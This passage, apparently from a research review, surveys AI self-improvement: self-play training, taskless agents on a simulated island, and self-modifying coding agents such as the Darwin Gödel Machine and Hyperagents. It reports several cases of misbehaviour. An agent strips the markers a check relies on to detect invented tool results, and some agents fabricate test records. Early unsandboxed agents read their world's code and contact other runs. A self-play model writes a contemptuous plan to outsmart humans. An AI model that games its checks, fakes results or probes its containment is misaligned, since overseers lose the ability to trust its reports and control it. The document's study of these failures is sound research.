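The passage is weak evidence of a dangerous goal. The prompt had asked for a program that requires deep reasoning, to be given to a "test subject" as an "I.Q. test", so a plan to outsmart the reader is close to the instructions. The model added the grandiose tone and the contempt for humans. Zhao and colleagues mention several worrying passages but print only this one. They do not report how often such passages occurred or whether Llama wrote them equally often before the training, and they describe no harmful action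 that followed. In later tests, safety scores fell after this kind of training, which is much stronger evidence of a change for the worse.

### New skills or elicited ones?

The better scores could mean that the model learned new mathematics, or that it now used more reliably what it had absorbed from human text. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

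pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128. If training raises the success rate to 50%, the model does much better on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 128 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. A model that has gained a new ability should stay ahead of the original even when it has many attempts.

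Chae and colleagues compared the 3-billion and 7-billion Coder models before and after Absolute Zero training, on programming and mathematics tests. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models did better with many, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the training mostly elicited an ability the models already had. The instruction-following Qwen's mathematics score is further evidence for this, since ordinary training by its developers had brought it to 37.0, close to the 38.4 and 39.1 that self-play reached.

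Chae and colleagues go further and argue that self-play cannot produce solutions to which the original model gives zero probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because language models give almost any text some tiny probability. In practice, the limit applies to solutions so unlikely that the model never produces one during training and so never gets a reward for it. Self-play might get past this limit if practice on easier tasks made the hard solutions more likely.

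Chae and colleagues found that the proposer's tasks did get harder during training. They collected 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and had the original and trained 7-billion-parameter models answer each one eight times. The trained model also wrote longer answers to the later tasks. This increase in difficulty does not show that the solver had gone beyond its original abilities, because the proposer is rewarded for any task that the solver rarely gets right.

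The researchers call the proposer the critical component, but performance fell only slightly when Zhao and colleagues left it untrained, which suggests otherwise. Changing the reward to peak at a 50% success rate lowered final accuracy by 2%. Chae and colleagues tested only one self-play system and two fairly small models.

A later paper, *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), provides similar evidence of elicitation. Before attempting a hard programming problem, a model wrote and solved related practice problems. Accuracy rose by 35 percentage points on problems the original model solved occasionally, although the model received no feedback on its answers to the target problem. The gains disappeared on problems the original model almost never solved.

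### Stronger self-play results in 2026

The best evidence that self-play can extend a model's abilities comes from formal mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every step of a proof. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write such proofs and a fixed set of 3,323 problems. For each unsolved problem, a proposer writes an easier related one. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and clearly stated it is, and the proposer's reward is:

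r = (1 − s) × Guide's score

The first factor is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the task is among the easiest 30% of the batch.

After 6.3 million generated texts, the small model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solves with four attempts per problem. The comparison favours the small model because it had trained on these problems and made far more attempts.

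A second comparison is a better test of whether the ability was new. Ordinary reinforcement learning made 4 million attempts, about 1,200 per problem, and never solved 1,346 of the problems. Self-play solved almost 10% of these after 8 million generated texts. It had used twice as much computation by then, but it had made steady progress on these problems from the beginning. As the solver came closer to solving a problem, it also trained on more of that problem's easier versions, as one would expect if they served as stepping stones.

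The unsolved problems and the Guide steered the model in this direction. When Bailey and colleagues withheld both and rewarded the proposer only according to the solver's success rate, the proposer wrote many difficult tasks, but practising on them solved no more of the target problems than ordinary reinforcement learning did. This version most resembles Absolute Zero, so its failure suggests that rewarding difficulty alone may lead to learning that is of little use elsewhere.

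Self-play with the target problems but without the Guide still beat ordinary reinforcement learning. After about 4 million texts, though, the proposer began to write needlessly complicated problems, which a shorter run would not have revealed. Eventually, more than 80% of its problems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length.

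*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) started two networks from random parameters and never trained them on human text, so they had no existing abilities for self-play to elicit. One network wrote programs that generated sequences of data, and the other learned to predict those sequences. The networks discovered recognisable mathematical sequences and gained in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the input without further training. This early result shows that self-play can create some abilities from scratch, though they are far more basic than solving competition problems.

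### Novelty rewards for language models

Chae and colleagues also found that the model's answers became less varied during self-play, as they do in other reinforcement learning on language models. A model that keeps trying the same approach is unlikely to discover a better one. Several groups have therefore adapted the novelty rewards from games, usually adding them to a reward for correct answers.

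A program first has to decide what counts as new in a text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe two approaches in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Some methods reward improbable words, which takes little compute but lets a model increase its reward by writing incoherently. Others judge the whole answer. i-MENTOR does this using prediction errors, as random network distillation does, while MERCI estimates how often the model has produced similar reasoning before. Nobody had compared these methods on a shared test, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues warn that answers can look different while following the same strategy. *SuS* (2026) tries to address this by rewarding surprise at the level of strategies, and reports better results on mathematics than existing methods.

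A common safeguard is to reward novelty only when the answer is correct. *ExTra* (2026) stores a numerical summary of each earlier answer to a problem and gives a bonus to correct answers that differ from the earlier ones. The safeguard requires problems with checkable answers, so this kind of novelty reward affects how the model solves a task but not which tasks it takes on. If the model finds a new way to cheat that the checker accepts, the cheat also gets the bonus.

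*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also limits the bonus to correct answers, but measures novelty by how unlikely the reasoning is under a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning. In the Atari games, the predictor kept learning, so the reward for a familiar room wore off. Because the copy is frozen, unusual reasoning can keep earning the bonus for as long as it is less likely under the copy than the model's other correct answers.

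## Coding assistants left on a simulated island without a task

Absolute Zero improved a model by changing its weights. A language-model agent can also gain skills without changing its weights, by saving what it learns as text or code and rereading it later. In 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) left such agents in a simulated world for 30 hours without a task. Several found a technique that the simulation's designers did not know was possible.

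### Voyager and its library of skills

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent that learned by saving code. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and played Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and making tools. Its overall goal was "discovering as many diverse things as possible". GPT-4 proposed each task based on this goal and the agent's possessions, surroundings, and past successes and failures. The agent then wrote a program for the task, ran it in the game and revised it after errors. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the agent had succeeded. If so, the system stored the program in a library, where later programs could call it. If the agent was still stuck after four rounds, it moved on to another task.

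In 160 rounds, the agent obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as rival language-model agents. When it was given random tasks instead of choosing its own, it obtained 93% fewer, because some tasks are too hard when attempted out of order.

The researchers then put the agent in a new Minecraft world and set it four unfamiliar tasks. It succeeded in all 12 attempts. Without the library it succeeded in 11, but needed up to nearly twice as many rounds. Another agent, AutoGPT, failed every attempt on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's library. Copying a file can therefore transfer a skill stored as code from one agent to another.

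Voyager's skills were unsurprising because the researchers wanted it to learn as much as possible and relied on what GPT-4 already knew about the game. That knowledge was sometimes wrong, so the agent occasionally set itself impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game.

### Thirty hours on the island

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT did not ask their agents to propose tasks, and they built a world that could not have been in any model's training data. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) had earlier given agents no task and let them keep memories and write to their operator. The MIT team also gave its agents a simulated body.

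The agents were 13 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent had its own island with platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. It received the positions and shapes of these objects as text, and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. There was no score. Whenever an agent ended its turn, a program told it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

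Every hour, the program restored the island and cleared the agent's conversation. It kept only the agent's files, which included a diary of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs the agent had written. Because the weights never changed, an agent could carry something over to the next hour only by writing it down.

The agents soon began doing different things. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire, the highest platform, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. It was too high to jump onto, so they stacked cubes or used the rock as a step. Four built towers of at least ten cubes. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at a triangle of cubes. Agent 12 drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours. Some agents occasionally paused and answered the program's messages with a single full stop.

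Cloos and colleagues argue that much of this behaviour meets the usual criteria for play, and leave open whether the agents experience anything. Whether the agents learned anything matters more to the question of unrequested skills, and their own records are not enough to tell. Agent 10, for example, recorded ten successful cycles of juggling two cubes and then extended the run to 50. The 50 cycles took 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that it had been grabbing the cubes just after letting go of them. It then added a correction to its diary and managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

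### Tests against agents with no experience

The researchers therefore tested the 13 agents against 13 newcomers, which were identical except that their memory files contained only the initial instructions. Each agent had one hour on a fresh island for each of four goals that nobody had mentioned during the 30 hours.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 62% built more than two; the best built 16 | 15% built more than two; the best built 6 |
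| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only four blocks | Every agent managed more than four |

The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build a third, an agent has to know that new cubes appear when the rock hits something hard enough. The researchers put this rule into the world to see whether agents would find it, and almost all of the 13 agents did.

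At least one newcomer also found the rule during its test. The agent built two towers, said this was the maximum and began looking around. It noticed an extra cube near the rock, threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and ended up with five towers. So an hour with a goal can be enough to find the rule, but the experienced agents already had it in their notes.

The lack of improvement on the tallest tower may be because agents can learn all they need for it within the hour, as Cloos and colleagues suggest. Some of the experienced agents also had notes that made them worse, which could be another reason.

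### Erasing techniques from memory

Because everything the agents had learned was in text files, the researchers could remove one piece of knowledge and leave the rest. They deleted every mention of a technique from an agent's files, then ran the edited and original versions five times on each goal.

When the researchers removed Agent 2's notes on breaking the rock, its typical score fell from six towers to two, the number that the original cubes allow. Its scores on the other three goals did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the notes caused the higher score. But the researchers edited the files of only three selected agents, and the five runs all tested the same notes, so the results do not show how often such an effect would occur.

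Agent 7's notes wrongly stated that placing blocks did not stack them reliably and that throwing them worked better. When the researchers deleted this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. The study's replay page, *Is this Machine Playing?*, mentions an agent whose false belief about placing blocks reduced its tower count about tenfold.

Agent 12 noted that jumping lifted it only about two centimetres, labelled the note "verified", and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. It never stood on a raised platform during the 30 hours or in the tests, although the same model climbed in the other 12 runs. A tester who saw only this agent would have underestimated what the model could do.

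### The mid-jump throw

The researchers had not planned every rule of the island. They described the world to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which wrote the program for it. The program included a rule that their description had not mentioned, under which a thrown object picks up part of the thrower's own velocity:

object's velocity = s × d + 6 × u + 0.35 × v

Here s is the throwing speed (at most 10), d is the direction of the throw, u points straight up, and v is the velocity of the agent's body. A block thrown straight up at full speed leaves at a speed of 16 if the agent is standing still, 19.5 if the agent is rising at 10, and 12.5 if the agent is falling at 10.

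This rule makes it possible to throw a block from the ground onto the Spire. The top is at a height of 20, and the strongest standing throw falls just short.

Agent 1 came across the rule in its sixth hour, when it threw a block during a jump to test how high the block would go. It had predicted a height of about 26, but the block reached 32.24. The agent wrote that it did not fully understand the difference. It first checked how high its body and a held block rose in an ordinary jump, which corrected a figure in its notes but did not explain the extra height.

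The agent then suggested that the block had inherited some of the agent's upward velocity, and devised a test. If the extra height came only from releasing the block higher up, a throw on the way down should also go higher than a standing throw, but if the block inherited velocity, the downward movement should weaken the throw. The agent predicted a lower peak, waited longer after jumping and threw again.

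| Throw straight up at full speed | Highest point of the block |
|---|---|
| Standing on the ground | 19.55 |
| Rising, 0.20 seconds after the jump command | 32.24 |
| Falling, 0.35 seconds after the jump command | 16.27 |

The falling throw peaked below the standing one, as the agent had predicted. In the next hour it varied the timing and found that earlier throws went higher, up to 43.95 after a delay of 0.10 seconds. It wrote this rule in its knowledge file. After a later reset of the island, it read the note and tried the same throw from a raised platform.

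The agent understood the mechanism but not all the details. It called a delay of 0.10 seconds optimal although it had tried nothing shorter, and it never measured the factor of 0.35. Agent 9 found the same effect but wrongly recorded that a block inherits all the thrower's velocity.

Cloos and colleagues report that seven agents recorded in their memory files that they had combined a jump with a throw for extra range or height. In a stricter review of the transcripts, six agents showed that they understood why this works, by explaining that velocity passes to the block and running a test that ruled out the height of release as the whole explanation. The six did so in hours 5, 5, 6, 13, 13 and 23, so a ten-hour study would have found only three of them. None of the 13 agents on Sonnet 4.5 or the 13 on Haiku 4.5, both smaller Claude models, made the discovery in ten hours.

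When the researchers erased the technique from Agent 1's files, its typical time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The edited agent still succeeded, but without the notes it had to work out a method itself. When the goal was to put more objects on the Spire, it placed more than the original agent, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable.

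A designer could have guessed what the robot dog on the play mat would learn, but here the designers could have discovered the rule only by reading code they had not written. This knowledge was also new to the model, which Anthropic trained before the island existed. The model could already notice a surprise and design a test for it, and the agents had 30 hours without a task in which to do so.

### The prompt, the sandbox and the lack of danger

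The agents had no task, but a file called SOUL.md told them that they were naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring and learning new things. To test its effect, the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

That result means the description matters less than it appears to, but the five agents still had some direction. They received the message to keep going and the same memory files. Instructions in those files told them to separate verified facts from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which encourages experiments. The researchers also compared only the range of activities and did not report whether these agents would have done as well on the four goals.

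The model and assistant made a larger difference. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, received the full description and did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported laying a pattern on the ground. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, so the assistants may account for some of the difference.

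The agents could do no harm on the island because it had no people to deceive and no locks or passwords, and whatever they broke was back in place within the hour. The mid-jump throw is clearly a capability outside the intended scope, but it is not dangerous.

Early runs, which had no sandbox, produced behavior closer to a security problem. Agents read the source code of their world. Some found other runs on the same computer and began interacting with them, and some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment. Cloos and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They responded by cutting the agents off from the internet, the source code and one another, and they recommend extra monitoring and containment for any agent with this much freedom.

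### Robots that practise before they have a task

Other researchers have used play deliberately, to prepare agents for work. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, let a team of language-model agents control a simulated robot arm by writing programs. As in Voyager, the agents proposed tasks, practised them and saved successful programs in a library. They chose each task by a formula:

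score = novelty × learnability

Novelty is the average of 1/√(n + 1) over every combination of an object and a skill that the task needs, where n is the number of times the robot has already tried that combination. Learnability is 4r(1 − r), where r is a cautious estimate of how often the required skills succeed. A task that uses one untried combination and has an r of 0.9 scores 1 × 0.36 = 0.36. A task that uses one combination the robot has tried three times and has an r of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the robot practises the second task. The score therefore favours skills that work about half the time, whereas the reward in Absolute Zero is highest for tasks that the solver rarely gets right.

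After 50 rounds of play, the system succeeded in 43.8% of trials on a set of new tasks called LIBERO-PRO, compared with 23.2% for a simpler agent that had not played. On a second set, MolmoSpaces, success rose from 21.0% to 38.0%. However, much of the gain on LIBERO-PRO came from a better system for planning and checking the robot's actions. A further experiment on LIBERO-PRO separated the effect of that system from the effect of play.

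| Practice beforehand | Simpler agent | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Random tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Tasks chosen by the formula | 32.3% | 44.3% |

Play with well-chosen tasks therefore added eight or nine percentage points, and random play added only about two.

Some of the skills were useful beyond the robot that had practised them. With the library, the simpler agent's success rate in another simulator, RoboSuite, rose from 40.3% to 49.1%. It lifted objects with two arms in 17 of 50 trials instead of 5, although the practice robot had only one arm. On a real robot, successes rose from 24 to 31 out of 80 trials, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues warn that a stored skill can worsen performance when it does not fit the new task.

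### Which goals do language models choose?

An agent without a task relies on its model to choose something worth doing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of five models with those of 175 people in a game. Players repeatedly picked one of six potions and guessed which two or four ingredients it needed, and in what order. After 144 turns, they took a surprise test on the recipes. The people were not paid for learning the recipes, so they did it largely out of interest.

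People guessed correctly 40% of the time during the game and 64% in the test, because they gradually worked through different potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but worse in the test. They tended to remake a potion once they had solved it. Three of the five models chose easy potions more often than people did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people and remembered the recipes almost perfectly, but even it chose less varied potions than people did. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as a human participant would, changed little.

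In the potion game, copies of the same model also differed from each other less than people did, whereas the agents on the island diverged widely. These results are compatible because the island offered far more than six options, and each agent began every hour by reading its own notes, so a small early difference could grow. The experiments also used different models. The five in the potion game have since been surpassed, although Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the newer GPT-5.4.

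*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against the idea that language models naturally follow up surprises. The researchers placed complete solutions in the environments where agents were working on set tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50% of cases. In over 90% of AppWorld attempts, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%.

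Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity about the environment. An agent may also have not used the command because doing so would look like cheating, which would be a matter of propensity. Either way, these agents had a task to finish, while an agent on the island that found a block flying too high had nothing more urgent to do. A model that overlooks surprises during a task may still investigate them when it can choose what to do.

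### Is this curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that the word does not fit current language-model agents. Schmidhuber, who designed the curious program of 1991, is one of the co-authors. When a language model is in use, they point out, its weights are fixed, so it always computes the same function from a text to the probabilities of the next word. An agent that tries many things changes the text that goes in, but not the function. To count as curious, they argue, an agent must meet four conditions:

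1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions because it expects to learn from them.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left its context, the text the model can currently read.

A fifth condition applies to open-ended curiosity, where the agent must also decide for itself what to investigate.

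By this standard, Voyager is not curious. Its skill library changes what it does next, but no part of the system scores its predictions or picks an action because the outcome would be informative. It still gained useful skills, so developers cannot rely on this definition of curiosity to tell whether an agent will learn something unrequested.

A model's predictions improve as its context fills with observations, and Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy the first two conditions. They argue, however, that it does not by itself make the agent seek out informative actions, and that the improvement is lost once the context is gone.

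Agent 1 on the island seems to go further. It predicted the height of a throw, revised its explanation when the prediction failed, and chose the falling throw because the result would distinguish between two explanations. Its notes preserved the rule through the hourly resets. To test the fourth condition, Amayuelas and colleagues propose clearing an agent's context, once with its stored memory intact and once with it erased, and comparing the agent's predictions. The memory-erasing experiments were similar, but they measured success at a goal instead of prediction accuracy.

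The third condition is harder to establish from a single well-chosen episode. In the proposed test, researchers offer an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and check whether it prefers the most informative one. The preference should then disappear when they switch off the signal that rewards learning. The island agents had no separate signal to switch off, so if they had such a preference, it came from the model's weights or its instructions.

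## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

The agents on the island kept what they learned in notes and small programs, while the software that connected the model to its tools stayed the same. A coding agent can edit that software too, because it is also code. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around a language model. They note that changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to reverse than retraining the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 and its successor, Hyperagents, change only the scaffold, and both have built themselves tools that no developer specified.

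### A test in place of a proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice and test the changes instead. Their system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats four steps.

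1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive and attempts more tasks. If not, the system discards it.

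The choice of parent depends on an agent's score, a, and on n, the number of its offspring that can still edit code:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the agents' weights. The weight is the product of two factors. The first rises with the agent's score. The second is a novelty bonus that shrinks each time the agent produces a working offspring, much as the reward for a room in Montezuma's Revenge shrank with each visit.

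| Agent | Score | Working offspring | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and new | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Strong and often used | 50% | 4 | 0.10 |
| Weaker and new | 30% | 0 | 0.12 |

Once the strong agent has four working offspring, the system is slightly less likely to pick it than the weaker one. The bonus depends on how few working offspring an agent has, not on how unusual the agent is, so a new agent that is nearly a copy of its parent still receives the full bonus. Novelty therefore guides only the search, and the goal is still a task score that people chose.

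### Results of 80 rounds

The researchers tested the agents on SWE-bench, which consists of real faults reported in Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in six programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. The best open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked by April 2025 scored 51% on the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which newer models have since surpassed.

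Versions of the system with a part removed did worse. The Polyglot figures in this table come from the 50 tasks the system used during its search, where scores were higher than on the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
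| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

The archive made the largest difference. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have dropped them. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents make better changes, mattered less. When the unimproved starting agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system.

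Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got similar results each time. They report no repeat runs on SWE-bench, where a single run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, so chance may account for some of the differences in the SWE-bench column.

### Ten changes to the code

The best SWE-bench agent differed from the starting agent by six changes, and the best Polyglot agent by four. In the SWE-bench agent, they were:

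- rejecting a solution that is empty or alters only test files, and trying again
- viewing selected lines of a file
- replacing a piece of text without rewriting the whole file
- summarising the conversation when it grows too long for the model
- producing up to three solutions and choosing the best
- showing the model its earlier solutions and their test results

The Polyglot agent gained similar editing commands and a fix to one of them. It also began using test results to guide repeated attempts and analyzing those results in more detail.

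The instructions asked for a general improvement in coding ability but didn't specify what form it should take. A programmer could have guessed most of these features, because people had already built similar ones into coding agents by hand. The model may have been recalling such designs from its training data. But nobody could have predicted which features a run would add, or how. For example, two agents that tried to add finer editing did so in different ways and got very different scores.

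The o1 model also saw the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could have passed on answers. The researchers read the logs and changes and found no sign that it did.

### Other models and programming languages

The changes would have been of little use elsewhere if they had suited only one model or one set of tasks, so the researchers ran the starting agent and the best agent for each benchmark with other models.

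| Benchmark and model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The paper concludes from both benchmarks that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support this, but a gain of about one point on Polyglot hardly does.

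The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent developed on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. Improvements transferred better between programming languages than between benchmarks. An agent developed only on Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as one developed on all of them.

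Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% with the simple scaffold and 59.5% with the better one, using the same weights. The model could already solve many of these problems, so a test with only the simple scaffold would have greatly underestimated it. The gain looks more like elicitation of existing ability than new learning, and a separate study has found that such gains do not always reflect a new capability.

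### Raising the score by defeating the check

In long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and made up the result instead of running it. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, describes an agent that faked a record of successful tests, later read it, and wrongly concluded that its changes had passed.

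The researchers set the system to fix this fault. They scored each agent up to 2 points for using its tools without inventing results. The software added special markers to the record of every real tool use, and a separate check looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate a faked record.

In 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem, for example by deleting claims about tools that had not run. Another reached a perfect 2 after two changes by removing the markers the check relied on, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the check could no longer detect them.

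This does not show that the agent meant to cheat. It could not see the checking code, and comments in its new code describe the change as a switch to a more structured record. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked as parents, so such a change would tend to spread through the archive whatever the reason for it. However, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that agents defeated the check more often when they could see how it worked, though the paper does not give the rates, so some of the cases may have been deliberate.

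*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) calls this kind of failure, in which a proxy measure improves but the real objective does not, central to systems that repeatedly optimise code. The researchers caught this case because the archive records every change, which let them trace how the perfect score came about. Tracing gets harder as the changes become longer and more numerous.

### Changing the procedure that makes the changes

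The Darwin Gödel Machine uses o1 to look for improvements, but it cannot edit the instructions people wrote for that search. This matters little for programming, since an agent that gets better at fixing code also gets better at fixing its own. Progress on an unrelated skill, such as writing poems, does not make an agent better at improving its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first appeared March 2026) combines both jobs in one editable program. The task agent does the work the benchmark measures, and the meta agent changes the program, including its own code. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It also receives earlier results and the number of rounds left. The archive works as before, except that the midpoint of the score formula is the average of the three best scores instead of a fixed 50%.

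The researchers tested the system on programming, where it did about as well as its predecessor, and on two other tasks. In one, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median scores over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
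|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review overstates what the system learned. The starting agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A later agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so about 0.5 is a fairer baseline. Hyperagents' lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but Hyperagents reached its scores without that human work.

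### Tools for improving itself

The paper describes seven kinds of tool that the meta agent built without a request for any of them:

- an analysis of earlier results
- plans that depend on how many rounds are left
- a warning when nearly all answers are the same
- a record of scores over time
- reusable templates for prompts
- a review of which changes had helped or hurt over several generations
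- a memory for conclusions and plans

The warning flagged the agent that accepted 99% of papers, and the agent's accuracy rose to 63% after a correction. The memory held entries similar to the island agents' notes, such as a plan to combine one version's strictness with another's balance.

The record of scores included a function that measured competence progress as the average of the last five scores minus the average of the five before them. Here the meta agent could use this measure to see whether recent changes were working, rather than receiving it as a reward.

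Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that such tools may arise spontaneously in capable systems that can modify their own code. But the setup made some of these tools likely, because it gave the program its past results to analyse and a count of the remaining rounds to plan around.

In a side experiment, the researchers let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially picked them at random. In every run, the system soon added a novelty bonus of its own, based on a standard formula that gives more weight to options with few trials. When it could rewrite the rule, the system averaged 0.491 over the two tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-designed rule, but these differences were not statistically significant.

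### Transfer to grading mathematics

To test whether the tools were useful beyond the original tasks, the researchers moved programs developed on paper review and robot rewards to a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and measured the gain:

improvement@50 = score of the best new agent − score of the starting agent

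| What they transferred | Median improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |
| Both, from the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.0 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so some of what the system had learned about making improvements did not depend on papers or robots. The experiment does not show which of the meta agent's tools were responsible, because the researchers transferred the whole agent at once.

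The transferred agents again started from a score of zero, and a large part of the early gain may have come from learning the answer format. Transfer mainly gave the programs a head start, and the advantage shrank with time. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, programs with a transferred start reached 0.640 and those without one reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds and that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

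### The developers' view of safety

Both teams ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and recorded every change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour, but warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could worsen an agent's misalignment with each generation. Other self-evolving agents have become less safe as they learned.

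Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that such systems could change faster than people can check them, and that the safeguards they used may not hold for more capable systems. They also expect the system to copy and amplify any bias in its data. In paper review, for example, it learns to agree with past decisions, fair or not. They say that hiding the final test tasks keeps the answers from leaking but does not stop an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the score it trains on.

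Their main protection is that the agent cannot edit the scoring program, the task data or the language model. The defeated check shows that everything else the score depends on needs the same protection. In that experiment, the agent could not edit the checking code, but it could edit the code that wrote the markers. The *Hyperagents* paper nevertheless proposes, as future work, letting systems modify their evaluation and eventually even their hardware.

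### Requested skills, means and general tools

Some of the reported changes improve a skill that the benchmark tests. Others add abilities that nobody specified but that help with that skill, and a few of these would help with almost any other goal too. Sorting the changes into these groups takes some judgement. The count here leaves out the experiments on invented results and on choosing parents.

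| Reported changes | Requested skill | Unspecified means to it | Means that also serve other ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Three kinds of change to the task agents in Hyperagents | 3 | 0 | 0 |
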